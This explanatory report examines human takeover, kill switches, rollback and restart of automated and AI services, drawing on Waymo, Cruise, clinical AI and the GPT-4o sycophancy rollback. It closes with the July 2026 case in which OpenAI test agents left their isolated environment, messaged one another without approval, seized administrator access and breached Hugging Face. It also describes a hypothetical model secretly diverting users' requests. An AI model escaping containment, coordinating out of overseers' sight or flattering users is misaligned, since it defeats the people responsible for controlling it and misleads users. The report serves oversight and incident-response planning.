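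Some requests to the human assistant are simple, such as checking whether a passenger has left the car, while others are for a path around an obstacle. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a 2026 letter that an answer takes seconds on average. In most cases the car resolves the question before anyone answers, and it can reject advice that its sensors show to be unsafe. The assistant helps interpret the situation and choose a response, but the car detects the problem and steers itself. This avoids steering over a network connection, where a delay of a quarter of a second could matter.

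Other companies set different limits on what remote assistants may do. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that Tesla's assistants can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, does not allow remote driving. Its trucks are designed to carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if no assistant answers.

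The car can reject some bad advice, but not all of it. The NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after an assistant gave it incorrect information. The car can check whether a suggested path is clear, but when it asks for help because it can't interpret a scene, it may have no independent way to check the answer.

#### How many cars one person can serve

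In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars. Its rival Cruise said in 2023 that it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, and that its cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time. At those rates, 20 cars would keep an assistant busy 40% to 80% of the time, and 43 cars would need up to 1.7 assistants. Waymo's cars must therefore need less help than Cruise's did, unless many are parked at any one time.

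Nobody outside the companies can check this, because all seven that Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often their cars need help. Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well a car drives, since the car resolves most of them itself. That is a fair reason not to use the number as a safety score, but a regulator would still need it to judge whether the company has enough assistants.

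One assistant can serve 43 cars only if few of them need help at once. If an event caused every car to need help 10% of the time, the 43 cars would need more than four assistants.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

A driverless car that can't wait for a person to help needs a fallback, and the usual one is to pull over. On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco while using this fallback. A car with a human driver had hit her and thrown her into the taxi's path. The taxi braked but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

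Cruise told federal regulators in its recall notice that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Moving out of traffic makes sense after a minor side impact, and the taxi began to move without waiting for anyone to look at what it had hit. Engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software to keep them still after a similar collision.

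Pulling over may well be the safer choice after most collisions, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. It is dangerous only in the rare case that someone is under the car, but then it is much worse than staying still. Waymo's letter describes a design in which the car alerts an operator within about a tenth of a second of a collision, but pulls over with or without the operator's confirmation. That design's safety depends on whether the car can detect that a person may be trapped.

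### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a human assistant that it is safe to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the cars sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some blocked traffic while waiting at junctions.

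Waymo (2026) gave more details in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo's cars begin to meet dark traffic lights and cross without notable trouble |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
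| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff call Waymo's hotline about a car blocking an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:32 p.m. | The city tells driverless car companies to avoid the area around a fire |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher is still on hold about a Waymo car blocking a fire crew |
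| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of problems with driverless cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the area affected by the power cut and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo cautions that some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as heavy traffic. The city cannot separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, and its staff were too busy to record every problem, but it counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

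A second way to reach a person is of little use if the same event overloads both. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo apologised at a city hearing and said that the surge in requests had delayed both remote assistance and the hotline.

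Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. The timeline supports that view. The cars crossed most dark junctions successfully, but almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the decision to suspend the service. The city had an earlier warning in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without getting effective help.

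Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to signal to cars that an area has lost power so that they send fewer requests. These changes deal with the cause of this backlog, but an earthquake or a network failure might produce different requests. Some cars may also need help in a particular order. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, points out that robotaxis were blocking one another, which assistants may find hard to sort out if they treat each car separately.

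### California's time limits

California has since set time limits for some of these steps. A state law in force since 1 July 2026 (text on FindLaw) requires a company to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. Each car must also have a two-way voice link that lets officials nearby reach a person just as quickly. The person who answers must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the official directs, or let the official move it.

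Officials can also order a company's cars to leave or avoid an area. The company then has two minutes to pass the instruction to its fleet. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), cars already inside must leave and no others may enter. Under the two-minute limit, the company would have had until 5:34 p.m. during the December power cut to instruct its cars to avoid the fire.

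The two-minute limit applies only to the company's instruction, and the law sets no deadline for all the cars to leave. A car stuck behind other cars, or waiting for an assistant, could receive the instruction on time and still block a fire engine. For such cases, the law requires companies to give firefighters and police access to any manual override in the car and to train them to use it. The override is a useful last resort, but using it takes firefighters away from the fire.

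People on the street may also fail to control a car with hand signals. According to the city, firefighters first try to direct a car with hand signals, then speak to the company through the car, and move it themselves only if both fail. In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars because they did not always stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo was still working on a remedy at the end of the month. Police often direct traffic by hand when traffic lights fail, so this fault would matter most in another power cut.

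### When clinicians overrule AI advice

A doctor who receives advice from an AI system usually has more time than a driver, and nothing happens until the doctor acts. Overriding the advice improves results overall if the doctor is right more often than the system when they disagree. Suppose they disagree about 100 patients, and the system is right in 60 cases and the doctor in 40. A doctor who always overrides the system will make 20 more mistakes than one who never does. To make fewer mistakes than either, a doctor must recognise which cases the system has got wrong.

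In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. On average, people and AI systems working together did worse than the better of the two did alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the system, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the system was better. Gaube and colleagues call outperforming both "synergy" and treat it as the most demanding goal of oversight, above taking over when a system fails and spotting its errors.

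Doctors working with an AI model can diagnose less accurately than the model alone. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors who could consult the AI model GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not, while GPT-4 alone scored about 90%. The doctors had evidently rejected or failed to use much good advice. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so unjustified overrides are likely to reduce accuracy more now.

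Written cases favour the AI system, however, because they include all the relevant information. At a bedside, a doctor may have information that the system lacks. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists made better assessments when they had the patient's history, which the AI system did not use. Seeing the system's predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, although the system was more accurate than most of them. The predictions improved radiologists' accuracy when the system's confidence was high but reduced it when its confidence was low.

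Hospitals use programs, simpler than AI systems, that check prescriptions against rules and warn clinicians of possible problems. Adrian Wong and colleagues (2018) reviewed 2,448 warnings that clinicians had overridden in intensive care and judged 82% of the overrides appropriate. Actual or potential harm from a drug followed about 3% of appropriate overrides and about 17% of inappropriate ones. The study was observational, so sicker patients may account for some of the difference. Because most of the overrides were appropriate, an effort to reduce overrides in general would mostly have discouraged good decisions.

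A hospital would do better to ask clinicians to give a reason when they override advice, and later compare the results. An override based on an allergy missing from the patient's record is probably sound. If a doctor's overrides come only from general distrust of the system and usually turn out wrong, the hospital can show the doctor the figures. If the overrides usually turn out right, the hospital should correct the system.

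### When a planned takeover is a real safeguard

The software company can reasonably plan for an engineer to take over the stalled database move. If the old database is still running and the agent has stopped, waiting does little harm, so the engineer has time to understand the problem. The plan would be much weaker if customers were already using a database with half their records missing.

The engineer also needs to know what the agent has done. The agent's software should automatically log which records it has moved, which commands failed and what remains. The engineer can then check this log against the database, because an agent that has made a mistake may also describe its work wrongly. Engineers who have never moved a database by hand will need practice, perhaps by doing one small move themselves every month.

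The company should test the plan by stopping agents at unexpected moments, including at night, and recording how long engineers take to describe the problem correctly and fix it. If the slowest engineers take too long, the company needs a fallback that is safe without them, such as keeping the database read-only until someone responds. It also needs to test the fallback in unusual cases, because a normally safe action can be dangerous in some situations, as pulling over was for a Cruise car.

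Even a well-practised engineer can take over only one task at a time. If a shared fault stopped all 1,000 agents and each takeover needed 20 minutes, ten engineers would need more than 33 hours to take over every task. The company can rely on takeover when a single agent stalls, but it also needs a way to stop and repair many agents at once.

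## Stopping, rolling back and restarting an AI service

People often call a means of stopping many agents at once a kill switch, which suggests a single control. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, as saying that a factory can have one big switch that shuts off every machine, but that for AI this is "more of an aspiration than a reality".

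### What a kill switch can turn off

An AI service depends on chips, buildings, networks and software, and people can cut it off at any of these levels. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that whoever has technical control of the stop at each level may not be the company that built or owns the technology. Stops at each level can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one address or disconnect many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or shut down the whole centre.

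Suppose the software company gets its model from an outside developer and runs its agents on rented computers. It might then have these options:

| Level | Who holds the switch | Narrow stop | Broad stop | What else the broad stop disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | The company that rents out the computers | Disconnect one chip | Cut power to the building | Other customers' work, and perhaps the monitors |
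| Network | Network staff or an internet provider | Block one address | Disconnect many addresses | Ordinary traffic, including engineers' own access |
| Model access | The model's developer | Refuse one kind of request | Withdraw the model | Every product that uses the model |
| Agent software | The software company | Stop one agent | Stop all 1,000 agents | Unfinished tasks |
| Accounts | The developer or the software company | Suspend one user | Suspend a whole company | Legitimate work by everyone on the account |

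Methods of stopping an AI service that act closer to the hardware are harder for software to block, but they disrupt more people. Cutting the power works whatever an agent is doing. Suspending one account affects almost nobody else, but it works only if staff have found the right account.

Some products offer both narrow and broad stops. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that can halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company's account. It blocks the credentials, such as passwords, that the agent needs for its work. MuleSoft says the stop works even if the agent tries to evade it. That is plausible where other systems check those credentials, but blocking them can't recover data the agent has already sent.

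Other proposals build the stop into the hardware. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists kill switches in chips and limits on the connections between them. Nitzberg suggests a chip that works only while it keeps receiving a message from the authorities, perhaps every minute. The Center for New American Security, a think tank, proposed a slower version, in which data centres would periodically renew a licence to keep their chips unlocked. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) opposes such schemes. The message and licence designs both make stopping the default, which helps if nobody can reach the data centre in an emergency. But a fault in the messages or licences could also stop thousands of chips that were working properly.

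The right way to stop an AI service depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend that officials ask where the incident is coming from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to contact them, and how anyone will check that it worked. For the agent that was copying customer records at 3:10 a.m., the answers might be that the incident comes from a single agent, that blocking its credentials would end it with the least disruption, that the on-call engineer can do this, and that staff can check by watching whether more data leaves the network. An agent that had escaped to computers outside the company would be much harder to stop. Several companies might have to act together, and they would lose time if they didn't already have each other's contact details.

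### From slowing a service to shutting it down

A company can often limit harm without stopping the whole service. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts methods from cybersecurity to AI models that turn out to be dangerous after release. It proposes five kinds of measure: restricting users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing capabilities, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. It treats a return to an earlier model mainly as a fallback for customers, but this can also be a way to limit harm.

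| Measure, from mild to severe | Example | What keeps working | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the service | Cap requests per hour | Everything, more slowly | One harmful action can still get through |
| Restrict a capability | Turn off web access or filter outputs | Other functions | The harm may come through another function |
| Suspend users | Block an account, or admit only approved customers | Everyone else's work | An attacker may use a stolen account |
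| Roll back | Return to the previous version | The service, with older abilities | The old version may have the same fault |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model or cut its power | Nothing | Everyone who depends on it loses it |

The order is approximate. For example, suspending one user is milder than turning off web access for everybody. Companies can also combine measures, such as by letting only approved customers use a risky function.

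O'Brien and colleagues recommend using mild measures readily and severe ones only on strong evidence. This works well when harm builds up slowly, because staff can try something stronger if the first measure fails. When harm builds up quickly, the damage done before staff discover that a mild measure has failed may be greater than the damage from stopping everything.

Let *c* be the cost of the mild measure, *s* the chance that it works, *C* the cost of a full stop, and *H* the harm done before staff realise that the mild measure has failed. If the full stop always works, it makes sense to start with the mild measure when:

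**c + (1 − s) × (H + C) < C**

Suppose the software company can turn off its agents' ability to send files for $100, with a 60% chance of ending a leak, while stopping all the agents for ten minutes costs $2,000. Turning off file sending first is better only if *H*, the harm done before the company sees that this has failed and stops the agents, is less than $2,750. If the agents are sending customers duplicate e-mails, the company should turn off their e-mail function and see whether that helps. If they are leaking records and each leak costs $50,000, it should stop all of them and then let the unaffected ones resume.

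#### Who can order a shutdown

Some of these measures can take effect automatically, like the limits that halt trading, but people also need to be able to order them, because an automatic trigger may miss an unexpected fault. O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with an invented incident in which a model secretly diverts users' requests to its own project, so the users get irrelevant answers. An automatic limit suspends most access once users have marked 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, but only a tenth of the irrelevant answers reach someone who can mark them. Even if those people marked every one, about 30% of all answers would have to be irrelevant to trigger the limit this way.

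In the same story, the security team works out by 5 a.m. that something has hijacked the requests. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team's leader consults the response plan and shuts the model down without asking them. A real company would need to give the leader the authority to do this in advance.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, took a similar position in October 2026. He wrote that an authorised person must always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). He compared advanced models to powerful employees, who may make mistakes or fall under an attacker's influence, and wanted the controls on a model's access and actions to be outside the model.

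To meet that standard, a company needs someone on duty at every hour who has the authority to stop the model, and a way to stop it that doesn't rely on the model's cooperation. The company also has to prepare for half-finished work. Many databases can group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do, so an interruption doesn't leave a group half done. An agent that has sent half of a batch of payments can't undo them this way, so its software needs to record each payment as it goes out.

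### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas. The timeline below comes mainly from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

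| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Before release | Automated tests look good, and most users in a small trial like the update; some expert testers feel that the model's behaviour is slightly off |
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins the release |
| Friday 25 April | OpenAI completes the release and starts two days of monitoring |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as it should |
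| Late Sunday night | OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts returning users to the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | All free users have the old version back; OpenAI expects to finish with paying users later that day |

OpenAI took about two days after the full release to recognise the problem. It then changed the instructions within hours. The full rollback took about another 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. Changing the instructions was a weaker remedy, but it reduced the harm while engineers prepared the rollback.

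The testers' unease was the best warning before release. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured it. It trusted favourable figures over a vague complaint from experts, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial figures were misleading because people often like flattery and may give an overly agreeable answer a good rating, so the fault could count as an improvement. The update's training had the same weakness because OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. A larger trial with the same ratings might only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong result.

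OpenAI could do all this fairly easily because it still had the old version and controlled the computers that ran it. But the rollback couldn't undo what users had already done on the model's advice. At the software company, returning the agents to last week's model would stop a new fault from deleting more customer records, but staff would still have to restore those already deleted from backups.

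### Customers who depend on the service

Shutting down an AI service may do more damage the more its customers rely on it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. Few customers could have depended on either by then. The researchers worry that companies will hesitate longer before withdrawing models that run inside many other products, because a sudden stop could break those products and even lead to deaths. The developer could also lose customers to a competitor whose model is still running.

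A fallback makes shutting down a model less disruptive, so developers are less tempted to leave a dangerous one running. O'Brien and colleagues suggest continuing to serve an approved list of safety-critical customers, returning others to an earlier model, or switching to ordinary software or human staff. They want developers to agree on these arrangements with customers beforehand and write them into contracts. In some cases, such as decisions to launch nuclear weapons, they would rather keep AI out than rely on a fallback.

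Human staff can replace only a small part of an automated service. If 1% of the software company's million daily actions can't wait, and each takes a person five minutes, the company would need about 104 people working eight-hour shifts. Reducing the urgent work to 0.1% would lower that to ten or eleven. The company therefore has to decide which customers and tasks come first, and the staff who would do the work need to practise it.

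Customers can also lose access to a model that has no fault. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a US government order to cut off foreign nationals led to a worldwide shutdown of Anthropic's two newest models, because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale. Nadella's principles include never letting an important outcome depend on a single model. A second model is a good fallback only if it doesn't share the first one's weak points. For example, two models in the same data centre would both stop if somebody cut its power.

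### What a stop can't reach

A developer can't recall a model once other people have downloaded its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). They can run their copies on their own computers, so suspending accounts or withdrawing the original doesn't stop them. O'Brien and colleagues therefore limit their proposals to models that the developer still controls. A website can stop offering the file, and a data centre can stop running a copy it knows about, but neither can delete copies elsewhere.

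A leak of one company's model weights can also force another company to withdraw its model. In a second hypothetical incident from O'Brien and colleagues, attackers use a leaked model to write requests that get past the safeguards of a more capable one. The more capable model's developer can't block these requests quickly enough. It considers keeping access open for approved customers, but fears that attackers could use the leaked model to break into those customers' accounts, so it withdraws its model completely.

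Even a developer that controls its model can use a switch only if it knows that something is wrong. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight of them all ten times. The attacks were meant to be difficult, so these figures don't show how often the monitoring misses ordinary faults.

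A stop may also come too late to prevent misuse. If a criminal has already obtained a dangerous design from a model, suspending the account prevents further requests, but the criminal still has the design. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said in September 2026 that a kill switch is not enough and that the use of AI for cyberattacks or bioterrorism is a more immediate concern, according to Slashdot's *Bill Gates Says an AI 'Kill Switch' Isn't Enough* (2026).

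Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that stopping AI globally would be almost impossible. But he thought local shutdowns could be enough for the incidents seen so far, and that they are "probably technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable. He was more worried that companies would not use their off switches, because a shutdown costs them money and helps their competitors.

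How much a partial stop helps depends on whether the remaining agents can spread. Suppose a fault affects 1,000 agents and a stop reaches 900 of them. If the other 100 carry on as before, the stop prevents 90% of further harm. If they copy themselves and double in number every hour, there will be 1,000 again after about 3 hours and 20 minutes. The stop would still give people time to find the remaining agents and block their access to new computers.

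Kill switches therefore won't contain every incident, but that is a poor reason not to have them. Most faults at the software company would involve agents on computers it controls. If a model could copy itself elsewhere, the company would have to rely mainly on preventing its escape. Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes a plan for responding to AI systems outside anyone's control, whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

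### Restarting the service

Once the service has stopped, staff should save the evidence before they start repairs, because a repair can destroy it. At the software company, this means copying the agents' instructions, recent records, exact model version and anything they have stored. Cutting the power may erase whatever was only in the computers' memory, so it is better to isolate the agents from the network and pause them, if that is equally safe. Nadella wants every meaningful action by a model to leave tamper-proof evidence that people can read, and he wants audits that don't depend on the model under review. Without these safeguards, the only account of what a faulty agent did might come from the agent itself.

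Engineers then look for the cause. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish between containing an incident, for example by disabling an account, and removing what made it possible. Containment may take minutes, while a repair may require retraining the model and testing it for new faults. They want extremely strict standards for restoring a model that could cause a catastrophe, with outside testers involved if possible. If no reliable repair exists, they think the developer should retire the model.

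A company should write down its conditions for restarting before an incident, when nobody is pressing it to hurry. The software company might require that:

- engineers can reproduce the fault on a test system and show that the repair removes it
- every agent has the repaired version, which someone has checked machine by machine
- a monitor now detects the fault in the saved records
- the stop and the fallback are ready for use again
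- somebody who didn't make the repair has approved the restart.

If engineers can't find the cause, the company can't meet the first condition. It could still offer a limited service, such as agents that read records but never change them.

In medical trials, the people who most want to restart don't make the decision alone. O'Brien and colleagues describe how AstraZeneca and other companies paused trials of Covid-19 vaccines and drugs when participants fell ill. An independent safety board investigates each case and can recommend restarting, staying stopped, or starting slowly with more testing. Regulators then review the recommendation. This can take a long time, and AstraZeneca needed approval in five countries to continue one trial. A software company couldn't wait so long after every fault, but it could ask an outsider to review the most serious ones.

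Contracts can create pressure to restart too soon. If a developer has promised that its service will be available 99.9% of the time, it may owe customers refunds for every extra hour the service is offline for testing. O'Brien and colleagues suggest exceptions to such promises for dangerous faults, so that the developer doesn't have to choose between breaking its contracts and putting an unsafe model back into use.

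#### Returning in stages

Restarting the service in stages limits the damage if the repair hasn't worked. If the fault made one action in 1,000 harmful, the company would need to check about 3,000 actions without finding a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is now lower, by the same calculation that applies to random samples. How long this takes depends on how fast the agents normally work.

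| Agents restarted | Time for 3,000 actions | Harmful actions a day if the fault remains |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 hours | 10 |
| 100 | 43 minutes | 100 |
| 1,000 | 4 minutes | 1,000 |

Starting with ten agents delays the company by most of a working day but exposes customers to a hundredth of the risk. The first stage should probably last at least a full day, because some faults appear only at busy times or during overnight jobs. Rarer faults take much longer to rule out. Ten agents would need a month to rule out a fault that affects one in 100,000 actions, so the company would have to start with more agents or accept less certainty.

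The checks must also be able to detect the fault. OpenAI first tried its GPT-4o update on a small number of users, but their ratings hid the model's sycophancy. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the figures looked good. It also planned trials in which volunteers would give direct feedback.

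The software company should likewise change its alarms and limits after an incident. It can run the saved records through a revised monitor to see how much sooner an alert would have come, then run an ordinary week's records through it to count the extra false alerts. Staff should also set a review date for any limit they tightened during the emergency, because it may otherwise stay in place for years after everyone has forgotten the reason for it.

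### What exercises have found

Organisations can rehearse a shutdown in a tabletop exercise, where they talk through an invented crisis. The US cybersecurity agency CISA held its first one on AI incidents with private companies in 2024. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*, it lasted four hours, and participants looked for ways government and industry could share information and work together.

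*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercises that RAND ran in 2025. Players acted as senior US officials responding to a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They later learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out and were spreading around the world.

In all four exercises, players doubted that the United States could shut down so many connected machines at once. They wanted to be able to shut down only the riskiest ones, but didn't know which ones those were or how to coordinate with the companies that made and ran them. Some suggested building physical switches into the machines, in case an attacker had taken over the software. Players also disagreed about the right response until they knew who was responsible. They would have confronted China over a Chinese attack, but needed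 its help against a rogue AI system.

European officials had similar problems in three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. Officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the model's risks. When a second model with downloadable weights and few safeguards appeared, they lost their leverage over the first developer.

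Exercises like these can show that a plan is missing, but not that a shutdown would work. The scenarios were invented, and only about a third of the 50 players in the American exercises were current or former officials. Still, both groups asked for decisions that governments and companies could make before a crisis, such as who can shut down which system and at what threshold.

### Testing the switch itself

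Someone also has to check that the switch works, because an emergency stop is rarely used and can be broken for years without anyone noticing. Chemical plants look for such hidden faults with proof tests, which make the safety system act. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, sets out what HSE expects of these tests.

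For a safety system that people need no more than about once a year, HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* gives a simple approximation:

**average chance of failure when needed = λT / 2**

λ is the rate at which dangerous hidden faults occur, and T is the time between tests. The formula divides by two because a fault is equally likely to start at any point between tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. If the software company's switch develops one hidden fault every ten years and the company tests it once a year, the chance that it fails when needed is 0.1 × 1 / 2, or 5%.

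The right test interval depends on the equipment. Risknowlogy's *Does the PFD decide the proof test interval?* describes a system whose owner has to test it every six months because its calculated risk becomes too high after that. If the calculation allowed 18 months but the manufacturer required a yearly test, the owner would have to follow the manufacturer's requirement. Instrumentation Tools' *Proof testing* gives a rule of thumb that the interval should be about a tenth of the average time between failures, and also about a tenth of the average time between emergencies. If the software company expects one runaway fault a year, it should test its switch about every five weeks.

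The person who has to use the switch may be less reliable than the switch. HSE says that designers typically assume a one-in-ten chance that an operator fails to take the correct action, even in a well-designed system. If failures of the switch and the operator are independent, the software company's overall risk is:

| Time between tests | Chance that the switch fails | Chance that the switch or the operator fails |
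|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% | 14.5% |
| 3 months | 1.3% | 11.1% |
| 1 month | 0.4% | 10.4% |
| 1 week | 0.1% | 10.1% |

Testing the switch every month instead of every year removes most of the risk that it will fail, but testing every week adds very little. Once it tests monthly, the company would gain more from training its operators or having the switch trigger automatically in the clearest cases.

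A full test of the stop switch would stop all the agents and disrupt customers, so the company could test it on a few agents each month and on the whole fleet once a year. If the monthly test finds 80% of hidden faults and the yearly test finds the rest, the chance that the switch fails when needed is about 1.3%, compared with 5% with yearly tests alone. The monthly test might not reveal that the switch can stop ten agents but not 1,000.

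The formula fits worn valves better than software, which usually breaks because someone has changed it. For example, an engineer might add a new kind of agent and forget to connect it to the switch. The company should therefore repeat the small test after every major update, choose the agents at random, and confirm from the network's records that they stopped.

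## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and entered the computer systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI had security alarms, on-call staff and the power to stop its tests at any time. Some of its staff had seen warning signs more than six weeks earlier.

The tests measured how well models can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards in its products to see the models' full ability. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them joined the attack. They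 obtained credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no sign of tampering with its public models and data.

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 gives the fullest account of who knew what, and when. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate the report's key findings. The METR team spent six days at the company, but its assignment didn't cover OpenAI's handling of the incident, and it did not check the report. The account of OpenAI's decisions therefore comes largely from the company itself, although much of it is unflattering.

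### The sequence and the delays

The table measures each event from 04:38 UTC on 11 July, when agents first obtained data from inside Hugging Face's servers.

| Date (UTC) | Event | Distance from the breach |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging unapproved messages, and agents using the internet without permission | 45 days before |
| 27 June | On-call staff trace a security alert to the agents and advise that the test need not stop | 14 days before |
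| 5 July, 19:50 | After an outage, staff open a security incident; they take the affected service offline that day | 5 days 9 hours before |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests | About 4 days before |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again | 3 days 5 hours before |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | From 0 to 2 days after |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown party | 5 days after |
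| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI receives its next reported alert | 8 days 7 hours after |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the tests | 8 days 13 hours after |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face | 9 days after |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the related models in steps | 12 to 18 days after |

After the restart, OpenAI had about 76 hours to act between the agents' return to the internet and the breach. Detection took 276 hours, so even an instant response to the alert of 19 July would have come more than a week too late. OpenAI then took another five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. The earlier warnings had left far more time to act.

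### Warnings that did not reach the people in charge

OpenAI's staff noticed part of the problem three times before the breach. One team saw the unapproved messages in late May, 45 days beforehand. OpenAI does not say what the team did with the information.

On 27 June, on-call staff investigated an alert and identified both the test that had caused it and the agents' improvised message board. Their mistake was to let the test continue after they had found the right agents. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. Activity that resembles hacking may have looked normal in a test of hacking skill. But a pause would have caused little disruption, because no customer depended on the test, and even a small chance of serious harm would have justified it. The agents had taken administrator control of a shared software service on the evening of 26 June, and staff didn't discover this until 5 July.

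By then the agents had overloaded the service and caused an outage. The responders found the unauthorised administrator access and treated it as a security fault in the service. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. The team in May and the on-call staff in June had both seen that communication, but no one with authority over the whole problem had put the three observations together.

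OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company says more bluntly that they "should have", and it names weaknesses in escalation as a contributing cause.

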